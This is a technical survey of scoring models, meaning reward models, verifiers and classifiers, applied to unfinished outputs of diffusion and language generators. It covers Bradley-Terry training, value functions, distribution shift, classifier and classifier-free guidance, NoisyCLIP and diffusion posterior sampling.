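# Scoring models applied outside their training distribution

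## What scoring models learn and what they are asked to judge

A scoring model, or scorer, takes an input and returns a number that rates it, such as how well an image matches its caption, how helpful a reply is, or how likely a proof is to be right. Papers call these models verifiers, reward models, classifiers or critics, depending on the field. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026) gives a definition that covers all of them, a function v(x, c) that takes a sample x and a condition c, such as a text prompt, and returns a real number. The paper's experiments use scores as simple as the average brightness of an image or the size of its compressed file. Most scorers used in practice are neural networks trained on human or automatic judgements of finished work.

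Scoring models are most often used to select among outputs. A generator that receives the same prompt several times produces outputs of uneven quality, so best-of-N sampling generates N finished outputs, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use scorers to provide the reward when they train a generator. In both cases the scorer's input is a completed output, like the examples it learned from. Researchers now also apply these finished-output scorers, meaning scorers trained on completed outputs, to intermediate states, such as images that are still half noise, replies that break off mid-sentence and the opening lines of a solution. The scorers' training examples included nothing like these inputs.

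### Training on labels and on pairs

The simplest training data are solutions that someone has labeled right or wrong. The scorer outputs a probability p that a solution is right, and training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a right solution and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one.

Helpfulness and beauty have no answer key, so reward models for them usually learn from preference pairs: two outputs for the same prompt x, of which an annotator preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser). To turn comparisons into scores, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have used to rank sports teams. If r is the score, the probability that a beats b is

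P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the choices people made, averaged over the data:

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ].

A pair adds 0.13 to the sum behind that average if its winner scores 2 points higher than its loser, 0.69 if the two tie, and 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points lower. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for learning from pairwise preferences.

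*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states the assumptions under which the formula holds. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the larger sum. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the probability of picking one response over the other is exactly a sigmoid σ of the difference in their utilities. The formula uses only the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. When all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the loss either.

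Sun and colleagues also note that the data are sparse. A public arena that ranks chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or more than 26,000 matches per model. In reward-model training, each response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to score a response on its own record, so the network has to predict the score from features the response shares with others. This works as long as the response resembles the training data.

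Training does not constrain a scoring model's output on inputs unlike its training examples, because the loss is averaged only over those examples. Two networks may agree on every training pair, and so have the same loss, yet disagree completely about a half-denoised image. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports such disagreement even on complete texts. Its 25 reward models had nearly equal accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on data unlike it. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

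Unfinished text is further outside the training distribution. A reward model built on a language model produces a number at every token (a word or piece of a word), but the usual Bradley-Terry training uses only the number at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, compared the outputs of seven models trained this way halfway through pairs of replies. The reply that annotators had preferred got the higher number in 48 to 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. At the last token, it got the higher number in 84 to 94% of pairs. A benchmark of finished replies would have shown only the last-token results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the general point that accuracy, the share of pairs a scorer puts in the true order, may mislead when the outputs in use differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

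### Generators that work in steps

Intermediate states exist because modern generators build an output gradually. Diffusion models and their close relatives, flow models, learn by undoing noise. Training takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε.

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise), and the schedule α_t, σ_t sets the proportions of image and noise; σ_t is a noise level, unrelated to the sigmoid above. Flow models commonly use α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, so the state at t = 0.5 is an equal mixture of image and noise. From many such mixtures, the network learns a velocity, the average direction from image to noise at the point x_t. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and moves against that direction in small steps, often a few dozen, until no noise remains. Many image and video generators do this in a latent,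 a compressed representation that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The network's output at any step also yields a denoised estimate, the average clean image compatible with x_t, and many methods pass that estimate to the scorer instead of the noisy state.

Some samplers are deterministic, which means they draw noise once, at the start, and that noise determines every later step. Others add a little fresh noise at each step, so one intermediate state can lead to many different images.

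A language model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. Its intermediate state is a prefix, which is a clean piece of the final output with the rest missing. A noisy image is a corrupted version of the whole output, and a scorer may fail on the two for different reasons. Masked diffusion models fall between these cases because they start from a sequence of blanks and fill the positions in varying order, so their intermediate states are texts or images with gaps.

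### Reasons to score early

The simplest reason to score unfinished images is to save computation. Best-of-8 with a 40-step sampler takes 320 network evaluations, 280 of them for images that are then discarded. *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that runs K candidates only to an early step r, scores them there and finishes the best one. With a T-step sampler, this takes Kr + (T − r) evaluations, or 64 + 32 = 96 for eight candidates scored at step 8 of 40.

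Early scores can also steer the generator. Some samplers draw several versions of the next step and continue from the highest-scoring one. Particle methods keep a population of partly denoised images and occasionally replace low-scoring ones with copies of high-scoring ones. Gradient methods compute which small change to the noisy image would raise the score and move the image in that direction. Wrong scores harm all of these methods. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) explains that an error can make the sampler drop a promising continuation and use the remaining computation on a worse one, and that a sampler that only removes noise cannot return to the continuation it dropped.

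During training, a reward that arrives after 40 denoising steps or 500 tokens does not show which of them were responsible for it, and several popular training methods for flow models give every step the same credit. If each step has a meaningful score, the change from one score to the next measures what that step contributed, and the changes add up to the final score.

### What an intermediate score should be

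A half-denoised image is a poor image whatever it will become, so its present quality is of little use to a search. The useful quantity is a forecast. The value function gives the expected final score of the outputs that the state may still become:

V(x_t) = E[ r(x_0) | x_t ].

Jeon and Tao take this as the ideal output of an intermediate scorer, a scorer trained to judge intermediate states.

Training one requires no new human labels. Developers take a finished output, score it with the finished-output scorer, pair that score with an intermediate state of the same output, and fit a network f to predict the score from the state by squared error. To see what the network learns, fix one state x_t and write m for the average final score given that state. Then

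E[ (f(x_t) − r(x_0))² | x_t ] = (f(x_t) − m)² + Var[ r(x_0) | x_t ],

because the cross term averages to zero. The network can change only the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero at f(x_t) = m. And m is the value function. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) proves this for noisy latents, on the assumption that the network is flexible enough to represent any function of the state and the noise level. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies the same recipe to tokens: run the generator to the end, keep several snapshots from the way, attach the final reward to each and regress.

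The expected score of unfinished work depends on who finishes it. Nikulkov notes that the value of a text prefix varies with the model that writes the rest. In training on a fixed dataset, the rest comes from whoever wrote the dataset. A strong mathematician may recover from a poor opening when a weak one cannot. Image models have a similar gap. Clean images with added noise give the same target as states from the generator's own runs only when the generator is exact.

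Some methods aim at a different quantity, the soft value:

V_soft(x_t) = log E[ exp r(x_0) | x_t ].

The soft value is used in samplers that try to draw from the generator's own distribution reweighted by exp r(x_0), which makes an output e ≈ 2.7 times likelier for each extra point of reward. At time t, this reweighting multiplies the probability of each noisy state x_t by E[exp r(x_0) | x_t], up to a constant, and the soft value is the logarithm of that factor. High-scoring continuations get more weight in it than in the plain value, E[r(x_0) | x_t]. Suppose state A will end at +1 or −1 with equal probability, and state B will certainly end at 0.3. B has the higher value (0.3 against 0), but A has the higher soft value (log((e + 1/e)/2) ≈ 0.43 against 0.3). For rewards on a small scale, the soft value exceeds the value by about half the variance of the final score, so the two differ most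 at high noise, where the final score is most uncertain. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* nevertheless regresses the plain value, which trained more stably.

Research on mathematical reasoning has its own vocabulary, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution ends in the correct answer, and its training labels concern the finished solution alone. In the original design, training copied that one label to every token, so the model outputs a running probability of success; many later papers use the term for any verifier of complete answers. A process reward model (PRM) outputs a score at the end of each reasoning step and learns from labels on the steps. With y_i = 1 for a correct step, y_i = 0 for an incorrect one and p_i for the model's probability that step i is correct, the loss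 for one solution is

L = −Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ].

A process reward model (PRM) scores intermediate steps, but it is not necessarily a value function. Its labels record whether a step is sound, not whether the solution is on its way to the answer, so a true but useless step gets the full score. A PRM is closer to a value function when developers label each step by completing the solution several times from that point and checking how often it succeeds.

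### Distribution shift and information loss

Either term in the squared-error formula above can make an intermediate score wrong. If f(x_t) is far from m, the error comes from the scorer, usually because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs it was trained on and those it gets in use. Training on the right inputs can correct this. More training does not reduce the variance term, which is information loss, the part of the final score that no scorer could predict from the intermediate state because the state does not yet determine it.

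As a small example, suppose a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features, one coarse and one fine, both equal y on clean data. Independent Gaussian noise is then added to each feature, with standard deviation 0.5 for the coarse one and 2 for the fine one. A scorer adds the features with weights a and b and guesses the sign of the sum. Given y, the sum has mean (a + b)y and standard deviation √(0.25a² + 4b²), so the guess is right with probability Φ((a + b)/√(0.25a² + 4b²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

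| Weights (coarse, fine) | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 100% | 69.1% |
| 1 and 1 | 100% | 83.4% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 97.7% |
| 4 and 0.25 | 100% | 98.0% |

Every row is perfect on clean data, so clean data give no reason to prefer one over another. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls a task underspecified when the training set cannot show which of several predictive features will stay reliable in use. If training on clean data happened to produce equal weights, the scorer's accuracy would drop from 100% to about 83% on noisy data. Retraining on noisy data turns it into a noise-aware scorer, with weights proportional to 4 and 0.25, the inverses of the two noise variances, and raises accuracy to about 98%. The 15 points recovered by retraining had been lost to distribution shift. The log-odds of y given both noisy features are exactly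 2(4 × coarse + 0.25 × fine), so the retrained scorer already uses all the information in the features, and the remaining 2 points are information loss. With y as the final score, the retrained scorer's value function is tanh(4 × coarse + 0.25 × fine).

As in the example, broad layout in real images withstands noise better than texture does. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) shows denoised estimates from three image generators and reports that layout and object composition are visible very early. A scorer that relies on fine texture would then fail on early states that already show whether there are four bananas.

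Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy for real scorers, but testing a second scorer on the same inputs can provide a lower bound. Fan and colleagues took pairs of candidates in which an object detector later judged one correct and the other wrong. They measured how often each scorer preferred the correct one from a preview (the decoded denoised estimate) at step 8 of 40. On prompts about counting, the widely used reward model ImageReward scored 52%, close to chance, while a general multimodal model answering explicit questions about the number of objects scored 86%. Lost information cannot explain ImageReward's result, since the other model could read the count from the same previews. Distribution shift does not explain the whole gap either, because the multimodal model was also better at counting on finished images, where it led by 93% to 72%. On prompts that assigned different colours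 to different objects, all the scorers tested scored between 48 and 57%. The comparison does not show whether the colours were still undecided at step 8 or the scorers could not see them.

Their deterministic sampler complicates the strict definition, because the starting noise already fixes the final image. A scorer with unlimited computation could run the remaining steps and lose no information. The practical limit is then how much a scorer can extract from the state in a single pass.

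### Order among candidates and absolute scores

A search that picks the best of several candidates uses only the order of their scores. If noise lowers every score by 3 points, or compresses the scores into a narrow band without reordering them, the winner stays the same. Sun and colleagues argue that this holds for reward models in general, since any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same response. *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) therefore trains its early scorer to preserve the ranking that the finished images will have, so that the search does not prune the best candidate.

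Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that both orderings arrange the same way minus the share they arrange in opposite ways, and it is usually lower on the same data. *Verifier Matters* (Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2025) compared a video scorer's scores halfway through generation with its scores for the finished videos and found a Spearman correlation of 0.89 and a Kendall correlation of 0.73. Leaving ties aside, a Kendall coefficient of 0.73 means that about 86% of pairs kept their order. Both coefficients weight a swap near the bottom of the list the same as one near the top, although only the top matters for best-of-N. A correlation computed over many prompts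 at once can also be high because some prompts are easier than others, even if the order within each prompt, which the search relies on, is poor.

Absolute scores matter when a method compares a candidate's score with something other than the scores of its rivals at the same step. One version of Fan and colleagues' search finishes the first candidate if its preview score reaches a fixed threshold, and draws more candidates only if it does not. A fixed threshold assumes that a given score means the same thing for every prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) casts doubt on this assumption. In its test of 100 replies to each of 10 prompts, a reward model's scores departed from a calibrated scale on most prompts, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt. Particle methods that resample in proportion to exponentiated scores depend on the size of the gaps between candidates' scores as well as their order.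 Gradient steering also requires the score to rise in the right direction at every noisy image along the way, which agreement on the ranking of a few candidates does not test.

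## Image classifiers trained on noised images

Classifier guidance was the first widely used method for steering a diffusion model with a scorer during generation. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used it to generate images of chosen classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Earlier researchers had derived the basic step and tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images. The method uses the classifier's gradient at every step, while the image is still partly noise, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noised images.

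### From Bayes' rule to a sampling step

Suppose a diffusion model generates images of all kinds and a user wants one of class y. Bayes' rule for a noisy image x_t is

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) p(y | x_t) / p(y).

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x_t removes p(y), which does not depend on the image:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

A sampler that follows ∇ log p(x_t | y) generates images of class y. This gradient is the sum of ∇ log p(x_t) and ∇ log p(y | x_t). The diffusion model supplies the first term, which equals its prediction of the noise in x_t divided by −σ_t. The second term is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability, evaluated on an image at noise level t. A classifier trained on clean photographs has learned p(y | x_0) instead.

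The required classifier is a soft value function. Noise carries no information about the class, so p(y | x_t) = E[ p(y | x_0) | x_t ]. If the reward is r(x_0) = log p(y | x_0), the logarithm of this expectation is exactly the soft value of x_t. Ordinary cross-entropy training on noised images trains the classifier to estimate this quantity, provided each image keeps the label of its clean photograph.

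Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier used the downsampling half of a U-Net, the same type of network that did the denoising. They added noise to its training images the same way they did for the diffusion model, gave it the noise level as an input, and randomly cropped the images to reduce overfitting.

Without guidance, the diffusion model draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Guidance multiplies that density by p(y | x). The exact product is intractable, but the Gaussian covers only a small region if the steps are small, and there log p(y | x) is close to a linear function with gradient g. Completing the square then gives

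−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀg = −½(x − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ − Σg) + constant,

which is a Gaussian with the same covariance and its mean shifted by Σg. The sampler therefore draws

x_next ~ N(μ + sΣg, Σ),

where s is the guidance scale, equal to 1 in the derivation. A deterministic sampler has no Gaussian to shift, so it subtracts σ_t g from the noise prediction instead.

### The guidance scale and the ImageNet results

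When a scale of 1 was used on a diffusion model trained without labels, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like that class. Raising the scale to 10 increased the probability to nearly 100% and produced recognisable images.

Multiplying the classifier's gradient by s is the same as replacing p(y | x) by p(y | x)^s, so a larger s more strongly favours images to which the classifier assigns a high probability of y. In a one-dimensional example, two equally common classes have noisy examples that are Gaussian with variance 1, centred on −1 and +1. The diffusion model's gradient is tanh(x) − x, and the classifier's gradient towards the right-hand class is 1 − tanh(x). At s = 1 they add up to 1 − x, which is zero at the centre of the class, as it should be. At s = 10 the sum is zero at x ≈ 1.65. Samples then gather in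 a narrower range beyond the centre of the class, where they are less typical but harder to confuse with the other class.

Dhariwal and Nichol measured quality mainly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. Lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels they found:

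| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

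The best result came from guiding a model that already received the label as an input. For the model without labels, a scale of 1, which is correct in theory, made the FID worse. With exact gradients and small steps, that scale would have sampled from the true images of each class, so the worse FID suggests that the classifier's gradients were inaccurate, although errors in the diffusion model may have contributed.

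Guidance also lowered the FID of the label-trained models from 5.91 to 2.97 at 128 × 128 pixels and from 23.24 to 7.72 at 512 × 512. BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of the older adversarial type, scored 6.02 and 8.43 at those sizes. These numbers measure the benefit of guidance, not of training the classifier on noised images, because the tables include no classifier trained only on clean images.

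### Noised CLIP in GLIDE

Dhariwal and Nichol suggested guiding a generator towards a caption with a noisy version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Its training raises the dot product f(x) · g(c) for matching images and captions and lowers it for mismatched pairs in the same batch. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) did this in *GLIDE* with a 3.5-billion-parameter text-to-image model. They replaced log p(y | x_t) in the sampling step with the dot product. They also trained a new CLIP on noised 64 × 64 images with the same objective, giving the image encoder the noise level as an extra input.

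Crowson, a member of the online AI-art community, had already guided diffusion models with the public CLIP, which was not trained on noised images. That approach relied on aids such as data augmentation and perceptual losses. Nichol and colleagues report that noised CLIP compared favourably without them. They hypothesise that the public model gave weaker results because half-denoised images are outside its training distribution. This fits the rest of the evidence, though the two approaches differed in more than noise training.

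Noise training did not make CLIP a safe target for optimisation. In automatic tests, guidance by noised CLIP raised the CLIP score far more than classifier-free guidance, which uses no external scorer. Nichol and colleagues suspected that noised CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images that raise a model's score without matching the caption better, so they asked human judges to compare the outputs. The published Elo ratings imply that noised CLIP beat unguided sampling 69% of the time on matching the caption but only 52% on realism, and that classifier-free guidance beat noised CLIP 62% of the time on captions and 71% on realism. The CLIP scores came from the ordinary public model, so the guidance seems to have exploited errors that the two CLIP models shared.

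### Cost, noise and unreliable gradients

A noise-trained classifier is suited to the noise process it was trained on, so a generator with a different schedule or latent space generally needs a new classifier. Training the ImageNet classifier at 128 × 128 takes more than 200 GPU-hours. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* raises the same objection to training large reward models on noisy latents, since each new generator or better reward model would require another full training run.

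At high noise, even a perfect classifier has little to contribute. Applying Tweedie's formula, which links ∇ log p(x_t) to the denoised estimate, once with the class known and once without, gives

∇ log p(y | x_t) = (α_t / σ_t²) ( E[x_0 | x_t, y] − E[x_0 | x_t] ).

The exact guidance gradient points from the average clean image compatible with x_t to the average of those in class y. At pure noise, α_t is zero and x_t contains no information about the class, so the gradient vanishes and the best prediction for each of 1,000 equally common classes is 0.1%.

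At moderate noise, a classifier may predict the class well and still have the wrong gradient. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) gives an example in 50 dimensions. Only the coordinate x₁ matters, and the true probability of the target class is 0.5 + 0.3 tanh(x₁). Over most of the range, the classifier multiplies this by 1 + sin(n x₁)/n, which adds a ripple that becomes finer and shallower as n grows. At n = 1,000, its probability for the target class is always within one part in a thousand of the true value. But the derivative of the ripple, cos(n x₁), doesn't shrink as n grows. At x₁ = 0, the correct gradient of the log-probability is 0.6 and the classifier's is 1.6. At x₁ = 0.00314, the classifier's is about −0.4, so guidance would push the sample away from the class.

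When Sahu and colleagues raised n from 10 to 1,000, the divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones fell from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.34. With a ripple of height 1/√n, the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300 while the divergence fell tenfold.

In the same paper, Sahu and colleagues prove that low cross-entropy does guarantee good gradients if the classifier is as smooth as the true class probabilities. If the divergence is ε², the mean squared gradient error is at most about dε in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the divergence a hundredfold therefore lowers this bound only tenfold, and they construct a case in which no better guarantee is possible. They acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet some of the smoothness conditions.

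### Robust classifiers and ordinary ones

Adversarial training is one way to smooth a classifier's gradients. For each training image, an attack searches for the small change that most raises the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the altered image. To first order, the worst change of size ρ raises the loss by ρ times the length of the gradient, so this training penalises steep ripples of the kind described above. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applied it to noised ImageNet images, using Dhariwal and Nichol's architecture. On a handful of validation images, the robust classifier's gradients showed the object's features more clearly and contained less noise than the original classifier's. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adopts adversarial training for the same reason, citing a 2021 result by Srinivas and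 Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, dispute that guidance needs noise training at all. They took ResNet, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, and guided the same ImageNet diffusion model with it, without retraining. With 10,000 generated images at 128 × 128 pixels, they obtained these results:

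| Classifier and its input | FID |
|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier, noisy image | 8.27 |
| ResNet, noisy image | 8.61 |
| ResNet, denoised estimate | 7.17 |
| ResNet for the first 200 steps, noise-trained classifier for the last 50 | 6.94 |

ResNet did slightly worse than the noise-trained classifier when given the noisy image itself. It did better only when given the denoised estimate, which is closer to its training images. The results therefore show that changing the input can replace retraining the classifier, but not that ordinary classifiers can classify noisy images. The best combination used the noise-trained classifier only for the last 50 steps, where its confidence matched its accuracy better than ResNet's did. ResNet was better calibrated over the noisier steps. Ma and colleagues conclude that training on very noisy images did not help guidance.

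They then changed the classifier's gradient in two more ways. Replacing ResNet's kinked activation functions with smooth ones lowered the FID from 7.17 to 6.61, in line with the theory above. The second change altered the direction of guidance. A classifier's log-probability for class y is its raw output f_y for that class minus a term that grows with the outputs for all classes, so its gradient partly moves the image away from other classes and may lead to regions with few real images. Reducing the weight of the outputs in the subtracted term lowered the FID from 6.20 to 5.27. This gain is an empirical finding about particular ResNets, because cross-entropy training does not ensure that the change will work. Adding the same function h(x) to every output leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the reweighted gradient by a multiple of ∇h.

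A larger ResNet with all the refinements, including stronger guidance in the middle of sampling, reached an FID of 2.19 on 50,000 images. The noise-trained classifier's FID of 2.97 is the 2021 result, obtained without the refinements, so the comparison does not show how a noise-trained classifier would perform with the same smoothing and reweighting.

### Classifier-free guidance

For class labels and captions, developers soon dropped the external classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) obtains the guidance direction from the generator. During training, a fixed fraction of examples have their label replaced by a blank ∅, so one network learns to denoise both with and without the label. At each sampling step it makes both noise predictions, and the sampler uses

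ε_guided = ε(x_t, ∅) + s ( ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅) ).

By Bayes' rule, p(y | x_t) is proportional to p(x_t | y) / p(x_t), so the difference in brackets is −σ_t times the gradient of an implicit classifier. That classifier is noise-aware without separate training because the generator learned to denoise noised images. For GLIDE, Nichol and colleagues fine-tuned their model with 20% of the captions blank. They note that guidance can then draw on what the generator has learned instead of relying on a separate, sometimes smaller classifier, and that the method suits information that is hard for a classifier to predict, such as text.

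*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* also notes that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier, and raises the possibility that this partly explains good results on classifier-based metrics. This doubt applies to all the FID comparisons above, because FID uses features from an image-recognition network. Human judges in the GLIDE evaluations, which do not depend on such features, also favoured classifier-free guidance. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) describes classifier-free guidance as the standard method for conditional diffusion models, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) reports that it gives significantly higher quality in practice.

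Researchers also use it in scientific generators. In inverse design, they specify a property and generate structures that should have it. *Electronic Structure Guided Inverse Design Using Generative Models* (2025) leaves out the condition in 20% of its training examples and samples with a guidance strength equivalent to s = 2 in the formula above. This works because the condition was available during training.

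If a reward is defined after the generator is trained, as with a new model of human preference, the generator has no input for it. There are then no predictions with and without the reward to compare, so steering still needs an external scorer. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* lists prompt alignment, aesthetics, human preference and physical consistency as examples of such rewards, and notes that following its own scorer's gradient is similar to classifier guidance. Most methods for these rewards avoid training a scorer on noised inputs by scoring a denoised estimate instead.

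### NoisyCLIP

Researchers have since returned to noise-trained CLIP models to choose among unfinished images. In *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models*, Ramos, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present NoisyCLIP, which ranks candidate images partway through generation. They generated images with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model that denoises in a latent space over 50 steps, and kept the intermediate latents. A fixed linear map converts each latent into a rough colour image, which CLIP's image encoder takes as input. They trained only the image encoder, using 50,000 latents, to match each latent more closely to the prompt that produced it than to the other prompts in the batch.

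Unlike regression on a final score, this objective trains NoisyCLIP to recognise which prompt an image came from. A latent counts as a match for its prompt even if the finished image fails to follow the prompt, so the training labels don't identify failed images.

The best noise levels for training depended on when in generation the selections were made. Training on latents from steps 10–19 gave the best early selections, by up to 4 points, but poor ones near the end, while training on steps 40–49 gave the best late selections. Ramos and colleagues chose steps 20–29 as a compromise.

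The selected images were scored with VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to rate how well an image fits its prompt. Selection from latents at steps 21–30 gave 0.657 with ordinary CLIP and 0.709 with NoisyCLIP, while ordinary CLIP choosing among finished images reached 0.747. NoisyCLIP thus reached 95% of the finished-image score, but ordinary CLIP already reached 88% on the same latents. Training on noisy latents closed 0.052 of the 0.090 gap between ordinary CLIP's two results, or about 58%. The rest may be due to information loss or a remaining weakness of the scorer, and the experiment does not separate them.

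In a harder test, each model had to pick the true caption of a half-denoised image from five, four of them altered to be false. NoisyCLIP was right 51% of the time and ordinary CLIP 14.5%, less than the 20% expected from guessing. The same training improved image selection just as much for SigLIP, a related model, but raised its caption accuracy only from 14.7% to 19.4%.

For best-of-6, choosing at step 20 takes 6 × 20 + 30 = 150 denoising steps instead of 300. With 150 steps, NoisyCLIP's selections scored nearly 2% above those of the other scorers, but 2% below those that ordinary CLIP made from six finished images. This test therefore doesn't support the abstract's claim that NoisyCLIP matches or beats ordinary CLIP with half the computation. Without retraining, NoisyCLIP also improved selection by about 2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two generators of a different design, once their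 own decoders had turned the latents into images. A noise-aware scorer can therefore transfer between generators to some extent, although *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* builds its scorer on the layers of the generator it will be used with.

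## Finished-image scorers applied to a predicted clean image

Developers can use a finished-image scorer during generation without retraining it if they give it the predicted clean image instead of the noisy state x_t. Some methods then follow the gradient of the score, and others use the scores to choose among candidates.

### Tweedie's formula

The density of noisy images, p(x_t), is an average over all clean images x_0 of Gaussians with mean α_t x_0 and variance σ_t². Differentiating its logarithm gives

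∇ log p(x_t) = ( α_t E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t ) / σ_t².

Solving for the expectation gives Tweedie's formula, with x̂_0 for the denoised estimate:

x̂_0 = E[x_0 | x_t] = ( x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p(x_t) ) / α_t.

The predicted clean image is (x_t − σ_t ε(x_t)) / α_t, where ε(x_t) is the generator's noise prediction. For a flow model with α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, this equals x_t minus t times the predicted velocity. Computing it takes one network evaluation, plus a pass through the decoder if the generator works in a latent space and the scorer needs pixels.

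The average of the clean images compatible with x_t is sharp at low noise, when those images are nearly identical, and blurry at high noise, when they differ in pose, outline and background.

### Diffusion posterior sampling

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) was introduced in 2022 for inverse problems, where the goal is to recover an image x_0 from an incomplete or corrupted measurement y = A(x_0) + n. Here A is a known operation such as blurring, and n is Gaussian noise with variance γ². Researchers still use DPS for such problems. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface.

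As in classifier guidance, the sampler needs the gradient of log p(y | x_t), where p(y | x_t) is the average of p(y | x_0) over the clean images compatible with x_t. *Constrained Particle Seeking* (2026) notes that computing this average often means generating many clean samples. DPS replaces it with the single value p(y | x̂_0). According to *Denoising* (2024), this amounts to assuming that all the probability of x_0 sits at one point, its mean. Each step of the sampler then works as follows:

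1. Run the denoiser on x_t and compute x̂_0.
2. Apply A to x̂_0 and measure the squared distance from y.
3. Backpropagate that distance through A and the denoiser to obtain its gradient with respect to x_t.
4. Take the ordinary denoising step and move the result a little way against the gradient.

To steer towards a reward, developers replace the squared distance with −r(x̂_0).

Differentiating Tweedie's formula once more shows what the backpropagation through the denoiser does. The derivative of x̂_0 with respect to x_t is (α_t / σ_t²) Cov[x_0 | x_t], so the guidance gradient is

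(α_t / σ_t²) Cov[x_0 | x_t] ∇r(x̂_0).

The covariance removes changes to features that x_t already determines and keeps changes to features it leaves undetermined. The exact gradient of the soft value is (α_t / σ_t²) times the shift in the average clean image caused by reweighting each clean image compatible with x_t by exp r. The covariance-based gradient equals the exact one if the compatible images follow a Gaussian distribution and r is linear. Neither condition holds for real photographs and a neural scorer.

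In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to ordinary vision networks, including CLIP, a face recogniser, an object detector and a segmentation network, which labels the region each object occupies. In their account, networks trained on clean images fail on noisy ones because of the shift between the two kinds of image, so they score only denoised estimates.

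They also added two techniques, backward guidance and self-recurrence. In backward guidance, the sampler searches for a change Δ to x̂_0 that improves the score, then subtracts (α_t / σ_t)Δ from the noise prediction. Each search step takes less compute than a DPS gradient because it doesn't backpropagate through the denoiser. In self-recurrence, the sampler adds noise back after a step and repeats the step (eight times in the CLIP experiments). This reduced the artefacts that guidance alone often produced.

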